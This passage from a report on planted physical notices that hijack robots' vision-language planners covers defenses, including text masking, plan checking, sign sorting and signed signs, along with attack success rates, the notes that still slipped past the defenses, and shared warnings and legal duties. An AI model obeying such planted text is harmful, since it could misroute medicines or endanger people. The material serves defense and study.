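or about 2%. RSA may have counted some victims after it had discovered the campaign, so this is only a rough guide. In the main example of the notice, $d$ was 1 in 10, which limited the average to ten hits, however heavy the traffic, as long as removal was immediate. When $d$ is close to zero, ten times as many visitors means about ten times as many victims. A notice that causes only short detours would behave more like a watering hole, because its hits are easier to overlook.

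Planted notices may also attract a different kind of attacker. The iPhone campaign required 14 software flaws and at least two years of work, which few groups could manage. Taping a sheet of paper to a wall takes no such resources, so the people who try it may be more like the website owners in Google's scan, most of whom were joking, experimenting or defending their own interests. The activists who put traffic cones on driverless taxis are a closer match than an espionage group. This is a guess, since no attack using a planted notice is known outside experiments and demonstrations.

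Finally, the kinds of fixes that worked against watering holes are unlikely to give a lasting repair against planted notices. Apple's 2019 update closed the flaws in every iPhone that installed it, and Google added the addresses behind DarkSword to a shared blocklist that warns people away from dangerous sites. A notice has no web address to block, and its words exploit an ability that robots need and that an update can't simply remove. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". The hospital can end the attack on its premises by taking down the notice, but the same words could still work on the same robots in another building the next day.

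## What robot makers, robot owners and site operators can do

The hospital can't take the notice down until someone finds it. Until then, the outcome depends on how the robots treat text, which is up to their makers and owners. Defenses on the robot can work the first time it passes the notice, while defenses at the site mostly shorten the time the notice stays up. Warnings between owners let other companies act on what one company discovers.

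### Ignoring text, checking the plan and masking the image

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defenses on the sorting table, with the same 20 notes, orders and models as in their attack trials. The simplest added a sentence to the model's standing instructions telling it to ignore any text in the scene, which a robot's owner may be able to do without the maker's help. In the second, the same model received the finished plan in a separate request, along with the image and the original order, and corrected the plan if it didn't follow the order. In the third, software found text in the image and painted over it before the model received the image. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

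| Defense | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Masking all text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Depending on the model, the instruction cut the attacks' success rate by 75% to 100%, and the second check cut it by 85% to 100%. Masking stopped every attack in 5,400 trials.

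The remaining failures matter for the hospital corridor because one of the notes that caused them, the false calibration notice, resembles the notice about the closed ward. Even with the instruction in place, GPT-4o obeyed that note and one forbidding the correct basket every time its order included the full sorting rule. The two notes account for 60 of GPT-4o's roughly 120 remaining hits. The calibration notice was also among the few that still got past Gemini's second check. A second check by the same model can fail because whatever misled the model the first time is still in the image.

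Cutting the success rate by 75% cuts the number of hits by less than 75%, because the notice then stays up longer. In the earlier example with 6 robots an hour and one owner, reducing the chance of a hit from 0.5 to 0.125 lowers the expected number of hits only from 8.8 to 6.4. A 99% reduction in the success rate, like the one Gemini showed with the instruction, lowers it to about 0.7.

These trials used photographs taken from above, with the note always in the same spot, and the team didn't rewrite the notes to get around the defenses. Masking works only if the software finds the text. In a corridor, the software would have to find tilted, distant and partly hidden text at least as well as the robot's planner can read it. Chang and colleagues warn that ordinary text-recognition software often fails on low-contrast lettering. Masking also does nothing against rearranged objects. Defending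 against those requires a guard that predicts consequences, like the one in the *EnvTrap* study.

### What a robot loses when it ignores signs

All three defenses left the robot's normal performance on the sorting table unchanged. But the team measured this with the harmless greeting in view, so the robot never needed to read anything. Samarakoon and colleagues say the defenses could impair tasks such as identifying shelves and reading kitchen packaging or medication labels. A medicine robot that masks all text can't check the name on a tray and would miss a real wet-floor warning.

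A robot that can't use signs or ask for directions can do much worse in an unfamiliar building. Chandaka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans*, gave a robot 15 minutes to find a numbered room on a university campus. It succeeded in 7 of 12 trials when it could read directional signs and ask people for directions, but in only 1 of 12 when it could do neither. The experiment removed both abilities at once, so it doesn't show how much the signs alone contributed. The restricted robot could still read the labels beside doors, which it needed to recognize the right room. The gap was much smaller in a simulated hospital, where the robot succeeded in 8 of 14 trials with both abilities and 6 of 14 with neither.

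Other navigation research also relies on robots reading signs. *Follow the Signs* (Cao, Kumar and Curtis, 2026) uses a language model to infer room-numbering patterns in simulated floor plans. Its method beat the alternatives by more than 25% on a measure that combines success with route length. *SignNav* (2026) proposes sign-guided navigation for large buildings such as airports and hospitals, and describes trials in an office building with a robot that had no map.

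A hospital's regular delivery robots depend less on directional signs, since they can follow a stored map and receive notice of closures over the network. They may reasonably ignore these signs, as long as they can still read the labels on their loads. A robot could do this by masking text on walls but not on trays, although an attacker might then put the malicious text on a tray.

### Sorting helpful signs from misleading ones

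In April 2026, Chang and colleagues published a method meant to let robots keep using helpful signs. It sends three requests to a model. In the first, the model lists all the text and symbols in the image without acting on them. In the second, it compares this list with the user's order and a set of safety rules for the setting, and labels the text helpful or misleading. In the third, it makes the plan, ignoring the sign and following the order if the label is "misleading", or following the sign instead of the order if the label is "helpful".

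The table shows how often seven models followed each kind of text, in percent. The figures appear to come from the image-editing task, where the helpful lines were copyright warnings and requests not to alter the picture.

| Model | Misleading, no defense | Misleading, with sorting | Helpful, no defense | Helpful, with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 0.7 | 65.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 97.0 |
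| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5 | 0.7 | 45.3 | 100.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 90.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 38.0 |

The main gain is that the models follow more of the helpful signs, which most of them had been ignoring. Across image editing and household robot tasks, the models followed an average of 2.46% of the misleading lines. A simpler filter that removed all embedded text from GPT-4o's images blocked every misleading line, but also every helpful one.

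Both extra steps are necessary. When the team added only the step that lists the text, six of the seven models followed misleading lines more often than with no defense. Gemini's rate rose from 5.5% to 36.0%, and Claude's from 11.5% to 29.1%. Making a robot better at noticing signs can therefore be dangerous without a step that judges them. With only the judging step, four models followed fewer than 5% of the helpful lines.

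The method also worked in a few physical and edited scenes. A robot arm heeded a handwritten note saying that the paint on a toy was wet, and it ignored the words "stop look around" on artwork. In a drone-landing scene, the method rejected a "Safe to land" sign on a roof because people were visible there.

The drone could see that its sign was false, but a robot in the hospital corridor can't see around the corner to check whether the ward is open. The notice also looks like the kind of text the method is meant to make robots obey, a prohibition with a plausible safety reason. The misleading lines in the tests were easier to recognize because they were instructions to do something harmful or unrelated to the order, such as throwing a credit card in the bin. Nobody has tested the method on false warnings that would be sensible if they were true. If the judging step labels such a notice helpful,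 the planner drops the original order, which is what the attacker wants.

Three requests also take longer than one. If each took two seconds, a robot moving at 1 meter per second would travel 6 meters before it had a plan, so it would have to slow down or stop whenever it saw text. The method is also weak against computed patterns. When the attacker had full access to the Qwen model and altered the whole image, 34% to 56% of the misleading attacks still succeeded.

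### Limiting what a sign may change

A robot can't tell from the words "Ward 6 is closed" whether the head nurse or an attacker put up the sign, so it can't decide from the words alone whether to obey. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* therefore recommends that every piece of information reach the planner with a record of who issued it, what authority they have, whether anyone has altered it, how recent it is and which actions it may influence. Few defenses do this for signs. Of the 61 defenses in that survey, only 5 cover text and other meaningful objects in the robot's surroundings, whereas 46 cover the robot's actions and commands. A check on actions can stop a robot from hitting someone, but it can miss a tray delivered to the wrong room because the movement itself is safe.

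A fleet operator could apply the principle without knowing whether a sign is genuine. For example, an unverified sign might be allowed to make a robot slow down or wait, but not change where it leaves its load. If a medicine robot read a sign saying the ward was closed, it would stop and ask a dispatcher, who could phone the ward. An attacker could then delay medicines but not send them to the wrong place. Delays can still be serious, and the survey describes a separate type of attack, semantic denial of service, that uses apparent safety warnings to make a robot stop repeatedly.

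Robots that turn images directly into movements need a different precaution. It probably helps to give them a specific order at all times and to keep them from acting while they have none. *LIBERO-VIFO* tested seven VLAs on handling objects in simulation, while a cue in their camera images, such as a text label, an arrow or a sign, showed them a task. When a spoken or written order specified a different task, no model completed the cue's task. With no order, the models completed it in 32% to 60% of runs, although some of these successes may reflect habits learned from similar scenes.

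A general order to follow signs is riskier than a specific, safe order. In six scenes with hazards such as fire and sharp tools, one of the models completed the dangerous task in 13.3% of runs when ordered to do what the cue showed, but never when given a separate, safe order. According to the benchmark paper, the models may resist conflicting cues partly because they read poorly, so later models that read better could lose this resistance.

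### Sign inventories and stored maps

A site operator can make false notices easier to recognize by keeping an inventory of genuine signs that records each one's photograph, location, responsible department and expiry date. Staff can then remove anything that isn't on the list. A simple rule may work even better, as it did in Kelowna, where parking machines never carry QR codes. A hospital could announce that it never uses paper notices to direct robots, so any nurse or cleaner who saw one could take it down without asking.

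Regular inspections help most at doors, elevators and other places where many robots pass or wait. In the example with six robots an hour, if inspections cut the average time before an attack is removed for unrelated reasons from 24 hours to two, the expected number of hits would fall from 8.8 to 3.8. Inspections would then prevent more hits than a defense on the robots that stops three attacks in four, and they protect every company's robots.

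Robots could do some of the inspecting by comparing what they see with a stored map. *FOCUS* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a three-dimensional model of a warehouse on a first tour. On later tours, it uses the model to predict what the camera should see from its current position and compares that with the real image. Depth measurements show whether an object has gone, while differences in appearance show whether a similar object has replaced it. The system updates the probabilities that each object is unchanged, replaced or removed.

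One bad view could trigger a false alarm if the system counted it again in every frame. The system therefore gives the $n$-th look from roughly the same direction a weight of

$$w_n = \sqrt{n} - \sqrt{n-1}$$

The weights of the first $n$ looks add up to $\sqrt{n}$, so 100 nearly identical frames count as only ten independent ones. The system sets its alarm threshold by replaying the first tour, in which nothing can have changed.

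In a small simulated warehouse, the system found all 27 replaced objects and all 22 removed ones. In a large one, it found 56 of 82 replaced objects and 78 of 94 removed ones. When nothing had changed, it wrongly flagged 10.3% of the objects in the small warehouse and 3.2% in the large one. At those rates, it would raise about three to ten false alarms on every tour of a corridor with 100 mapped objects. The test in a real warehouse covered only removed boxes and fences.

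A notice taped to a bare wall is a new object, not a replaced or removed one. Xu and colleagues leave new objects to their map-building software and don't report how many it finds. *Foundation-Model-Driven 3D Scene Graphs for Mobile Manipulation* (2026) explains that new objects are harder to find than missing ones are to notice, because a robot can check where a missing object used to be, but a new one could be anywhere. Its system searches recent images for the types of object that matter to the robot's tasks. A patrol robot could search the same way for printed notices only, which should produce fewer false alarms than checking every box, though no one has tried it. If a notice was already on the wall during the first tour, it would become part of the map and the robot would treat it as normal from then on.

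The inventory can also be wrong. *Automatic Map Update Using Dashcam Videos* (2021) tested a method that compares traffic signs in video from a car with a stored record, and the method was 85% accurate. On a campus route where nothing had changed, it reported two new signs, and both were real signs missing from the record. A hospital that tried this would probably spend the first few weeks correcting its inventory.

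### Signs that robots can authenticate

A site can mark its genuine signs instead of looking for false ones. *bAdvertisement* (2022), a study of printed advertisements that driver-assistance systems mistake for traffic signs, suggests putting a QR code on every real sign and having cars ignore signs without one, although an ordinary QR code is easy to copy.

Codes that only machines can read bring a further problem. Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Smart Road Signs*, studied road signs with codes visible in infrared light. Such a code can include spare symbols that let a car repair damage. If any two valid codes differ in at least $d$ symbols, the car can correct up to

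$$\left\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

wrong symbols, or four when $d = 9$. But people can't see the code, so an attacker can change as much of it as they like without making anyone suspicious. The team therefore added a detector that treats an unusual number of errors as a possible sign of tampering. A complete forgery that is itself a valid code would contain no errors to count.

A digital signature would close that gap. The hospital would keep a secret key and give every robot the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Each official sign would carry a printed code containing a short message and the hospital's signature. The message would also need a location and a time limit, or an attacker could photograph a genuine sign and hang a copy elsewhere. Messages between vehicles already work in a similar way. According to *Deployment Feasibility Analysis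 of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (2026), a vehicle's full certificate specifies where and when it is valid and what its holder may use it for.

A robot at position $x$ and time $t$ would accept a sign with message $m$ and signature $\sigma$ only if

$$V(k, m, \sigma) = 1, \qquad \lVert x - x_m \rVert \leq r \qquad\text{and}\qquad t_0 \leq t \leq t_1$$

The first condition means that the signature passes the check $V$ with the hospital's public key $k$. The second means that the robot is within distance $r$ of $x_m$, the place named in the message, and the third means that the sign is in date. A copy of the sign on another floor fails the second condition if the location includes the floor, and a sign for last week's closure fails the third.

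A longer signature reduces the distance from which a robot can read the sign. The vehicle standard requires a 64-byte signature, while Falcon-512, which is designed to resist quantum computers, needs 666 bytes. With a 66-byte message, the smallest suitable QR code would have 41 squares along each side for the shorter signature and 93 for the longer one. On the same sheet of paper, the squares of the second code would be less than half as wide, so a robot would have to read it from less than half the distance.

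Signatures can't stop someone from covering a genuine sign, stealing the secret key or persuading an employee to sign a false message. A signed notice can also be out of date if the ward reopens early. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, makes the general point that knowing where information came from doesn't guarantee that it is physically correct.

A hospital may not need signs for robots that are already connected to its systems. It could send them closure notices over its network and use wall signs only for people. Digitally signed signs would then be useful mainly where network coverage is poor or a visiting robot isn't connected.

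### Where authentication breaks down

Burbano and colleagues object that authentication works only with a closed, well-defined set of trusted parties, such as the household members who may give orders to a smart speaker. On a public street or in a disaster zone, a robot may have to obey someone it has never encountered. They point to self-driving cars that struggle when road workers use signs to direct traffic. They also reject turning off a robot's ability to read, since that ability is one of the reasons for using these models. In their view, a robot has to judge whether an instruction suits its situation and mission.

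The objection is weakest in a warehouse, where one company usually controls the building, knows who works there and can require every robot supplier to accept its key. If a contractor needs to close an aisle, a supervisor can issue the sign.

A hospital has a wider mix of people in its corridors, including visitors, cleaners, outside technicians and firefighters, and a cleaner who has just mopped a floor won't wait for a signed notice. But few of these people need to tell a robot where to leave medicines. The hospital can therefore keep a short list of departments that may redirect robots, and let anyone's sign make a robot slow down or wait. This answers most of the objection, because only the instructions that could do the most damage need a signature.

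On a sidewalk, the objection is much stronger. Police officers, utility crews, builders, shopkeepers and residents may have good reasons to redirect a robot, often without warning. A city could issue signed signs with its construction permits, but not in the first few minutes of a burst pipe or a police cordon. A sidewalk robot that obeyed only signed signs might drive into wet concrete. It would be safer for the robot to stop at unsigned signs and call a remote operator, though the operator might also believe a false sign.

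### Warnings between owners

A defense that protects one company's robots can leave another's worse off. Suppose half of the 6 robots an hour carry medicines and half carry linen, and the hospital removes the notice as soon as a failure in either fleet exposes it. Without defenses, each fleet would take 4.4 hits on average. If the medicine robots' company makes them immune, the linen robots would take 7.8 on average, because the medicine robots no longer have the failures that could expose the notice.

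If robots report the signs they reject, site operators can remove those signs before they affect more robots. If one in ten passing medicine robots reported the notice and the hospital took it down at once, the expected number of hits on the linen robots would fall to 3.1. Some models already produce the information needed for such reports. In the sorting trials without defenses, Gemini's stated reasoning included an explicit rejection of the note in about 30% of the failed attacks, or roughly 376 times. Masking software could also save a picture of whatever it painted over for a person to review.

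A useful warning would contain the place, the time, a photograph of the scene and what the robot did or declined to do. It could leave out the customer, the load and the rest of the route, which competing companies would want to keep private. It should also expire, because a location, unlike a malicious web address, becomes harmless once someone removes the planted object.

In a hospital or warehouse, the site operator is the natural choice to run the list, since it can send someone to check and doesn't compete with the robot companies. On public sidewalks, the city could run it and make reporting a condition of its permits, such as those Washington gave to several delivery companies in 2026. An industry body could cover many cities but would have no staff on the street to take anything down.

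### How false reports could close a place

Anyone who could submit false warnings to a shared list could keep robots out of a corridor without planting anything there. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 smartphones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on nearly empty streets because the phones looked like many separate drivers. The operator of a list for robots would have to verify which company each report came from and count all of that company's robots as one source. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* recommends similar checks on claims robots make to each other, including whether independent evidence supports them.

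Honest mistakes could cause nearly as much trouble. Suppose each of two companies sends 3 robots an hour past a spot in a corridor, day and night, and 1% of passes produce a false warning. If a single warning closes the corridor, it will close by mistake about 1.4 times a day. If closure requires warnings from both companies within an hour, it will close by mistake about once every 23 days.

But the stricter rule also delays the response to a real attack. If half of the passing robots are hit and one hit in ten leads to a warning, the first warning takes an average of 3 hours 20 minutes, while two matching warnings take roughly a day. It would be better to inspect after one warning and close the corridor only if the inspector finds something or several companies agree. A hospital can manage one or two unnecessary inspections a day, but a city with hundreds of street corners probably can't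 inspect after every warning, so robots there might respond to a single warning by ignoring text at that spot for a few hours.

An attacker could exploit even verified reports. To keep robots out of a corridor, they could hang an obviously hostile notice there and wait for genuine warnings to get the corridor closed. Quick inspection limits this attack as well.

### Schemes that could carry the warnings

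Parts of such a system already exist. VDA 5050, a standard from two German industry associations, lets one control system direct mobile robots from different makers and receive reports of their positions and errors. The interoperability standard from MassRobotics, an American robotics organization, lets robots from different makers share their location and status. Open-RMF, a free software project, coordinates several fleets with doors and elevators and can close routes to robots. All three mainly manage traffic and status, so warnings about suspicious signs would need an agreed format.

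The closest models for sharing between companies are information sharing and analysis centers, where members of an industry exchange reports about threats. Carmakers founded one in the United States in 2015, and health-care organizations have their own. Such centers could circulate the wording of a planted notice or a description of the method, but warnings about a notice that stays up for three hours need a faster channel.

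Browser blocklists, like the one Google used against DarkSword, are fast, and a site's owner can ask for a review after cleaning the site up. A blocklist of places would need a similar review process, or a single attack could keep robots out of a corridor long after the planted notice was gone. It would also be less precise than blocking one website, because closing the only corridor to a ward affects every delivery there.

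### Who has to act under European law

The Machinery Regulation, one of two European Union laws that place duties on robot makers, was adopted in 2023 and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Where the risks call for it, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. That wording isn't limited to attacks over a network, so it could cover a sign that makes a robot drive into someone. It probably wouldn't cover a notice that only makes a robot deliver linen to the wrong room.

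The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products with digital components, though not medical devices or type-approved cars. Under the original timetable, its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. It must also inform affected users. The act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A robot's tendency to obey planted notices might qualify, but it is not established how authorities would treat such a case.

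Neither law regulates the notice, which is a sheet of paper and not part of any robot. The laws don't require the hospital to look for it or take it down, or the medicine company, as the owner of its robots, to warn the linen company. Under the duty to inform users, both companies might get a warning if they bought their robots from the same maker, but only one might if they used different makers.

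The hospital's duties come mainly from workplace safety law. Under a 1989 EU directive that member states have written into their national laws, employers must protect their workers in every aspect of their work. Employers who share a workplace must also coordinate their precautions and inform one another of risks. If a planted notice endangered staff, this duty could apply to the hospital and to any robot company with employees in the building, whoever owned the robots or the notice. The directive wouldn't help much on a sidewalk, where most people at risk are passers-by.
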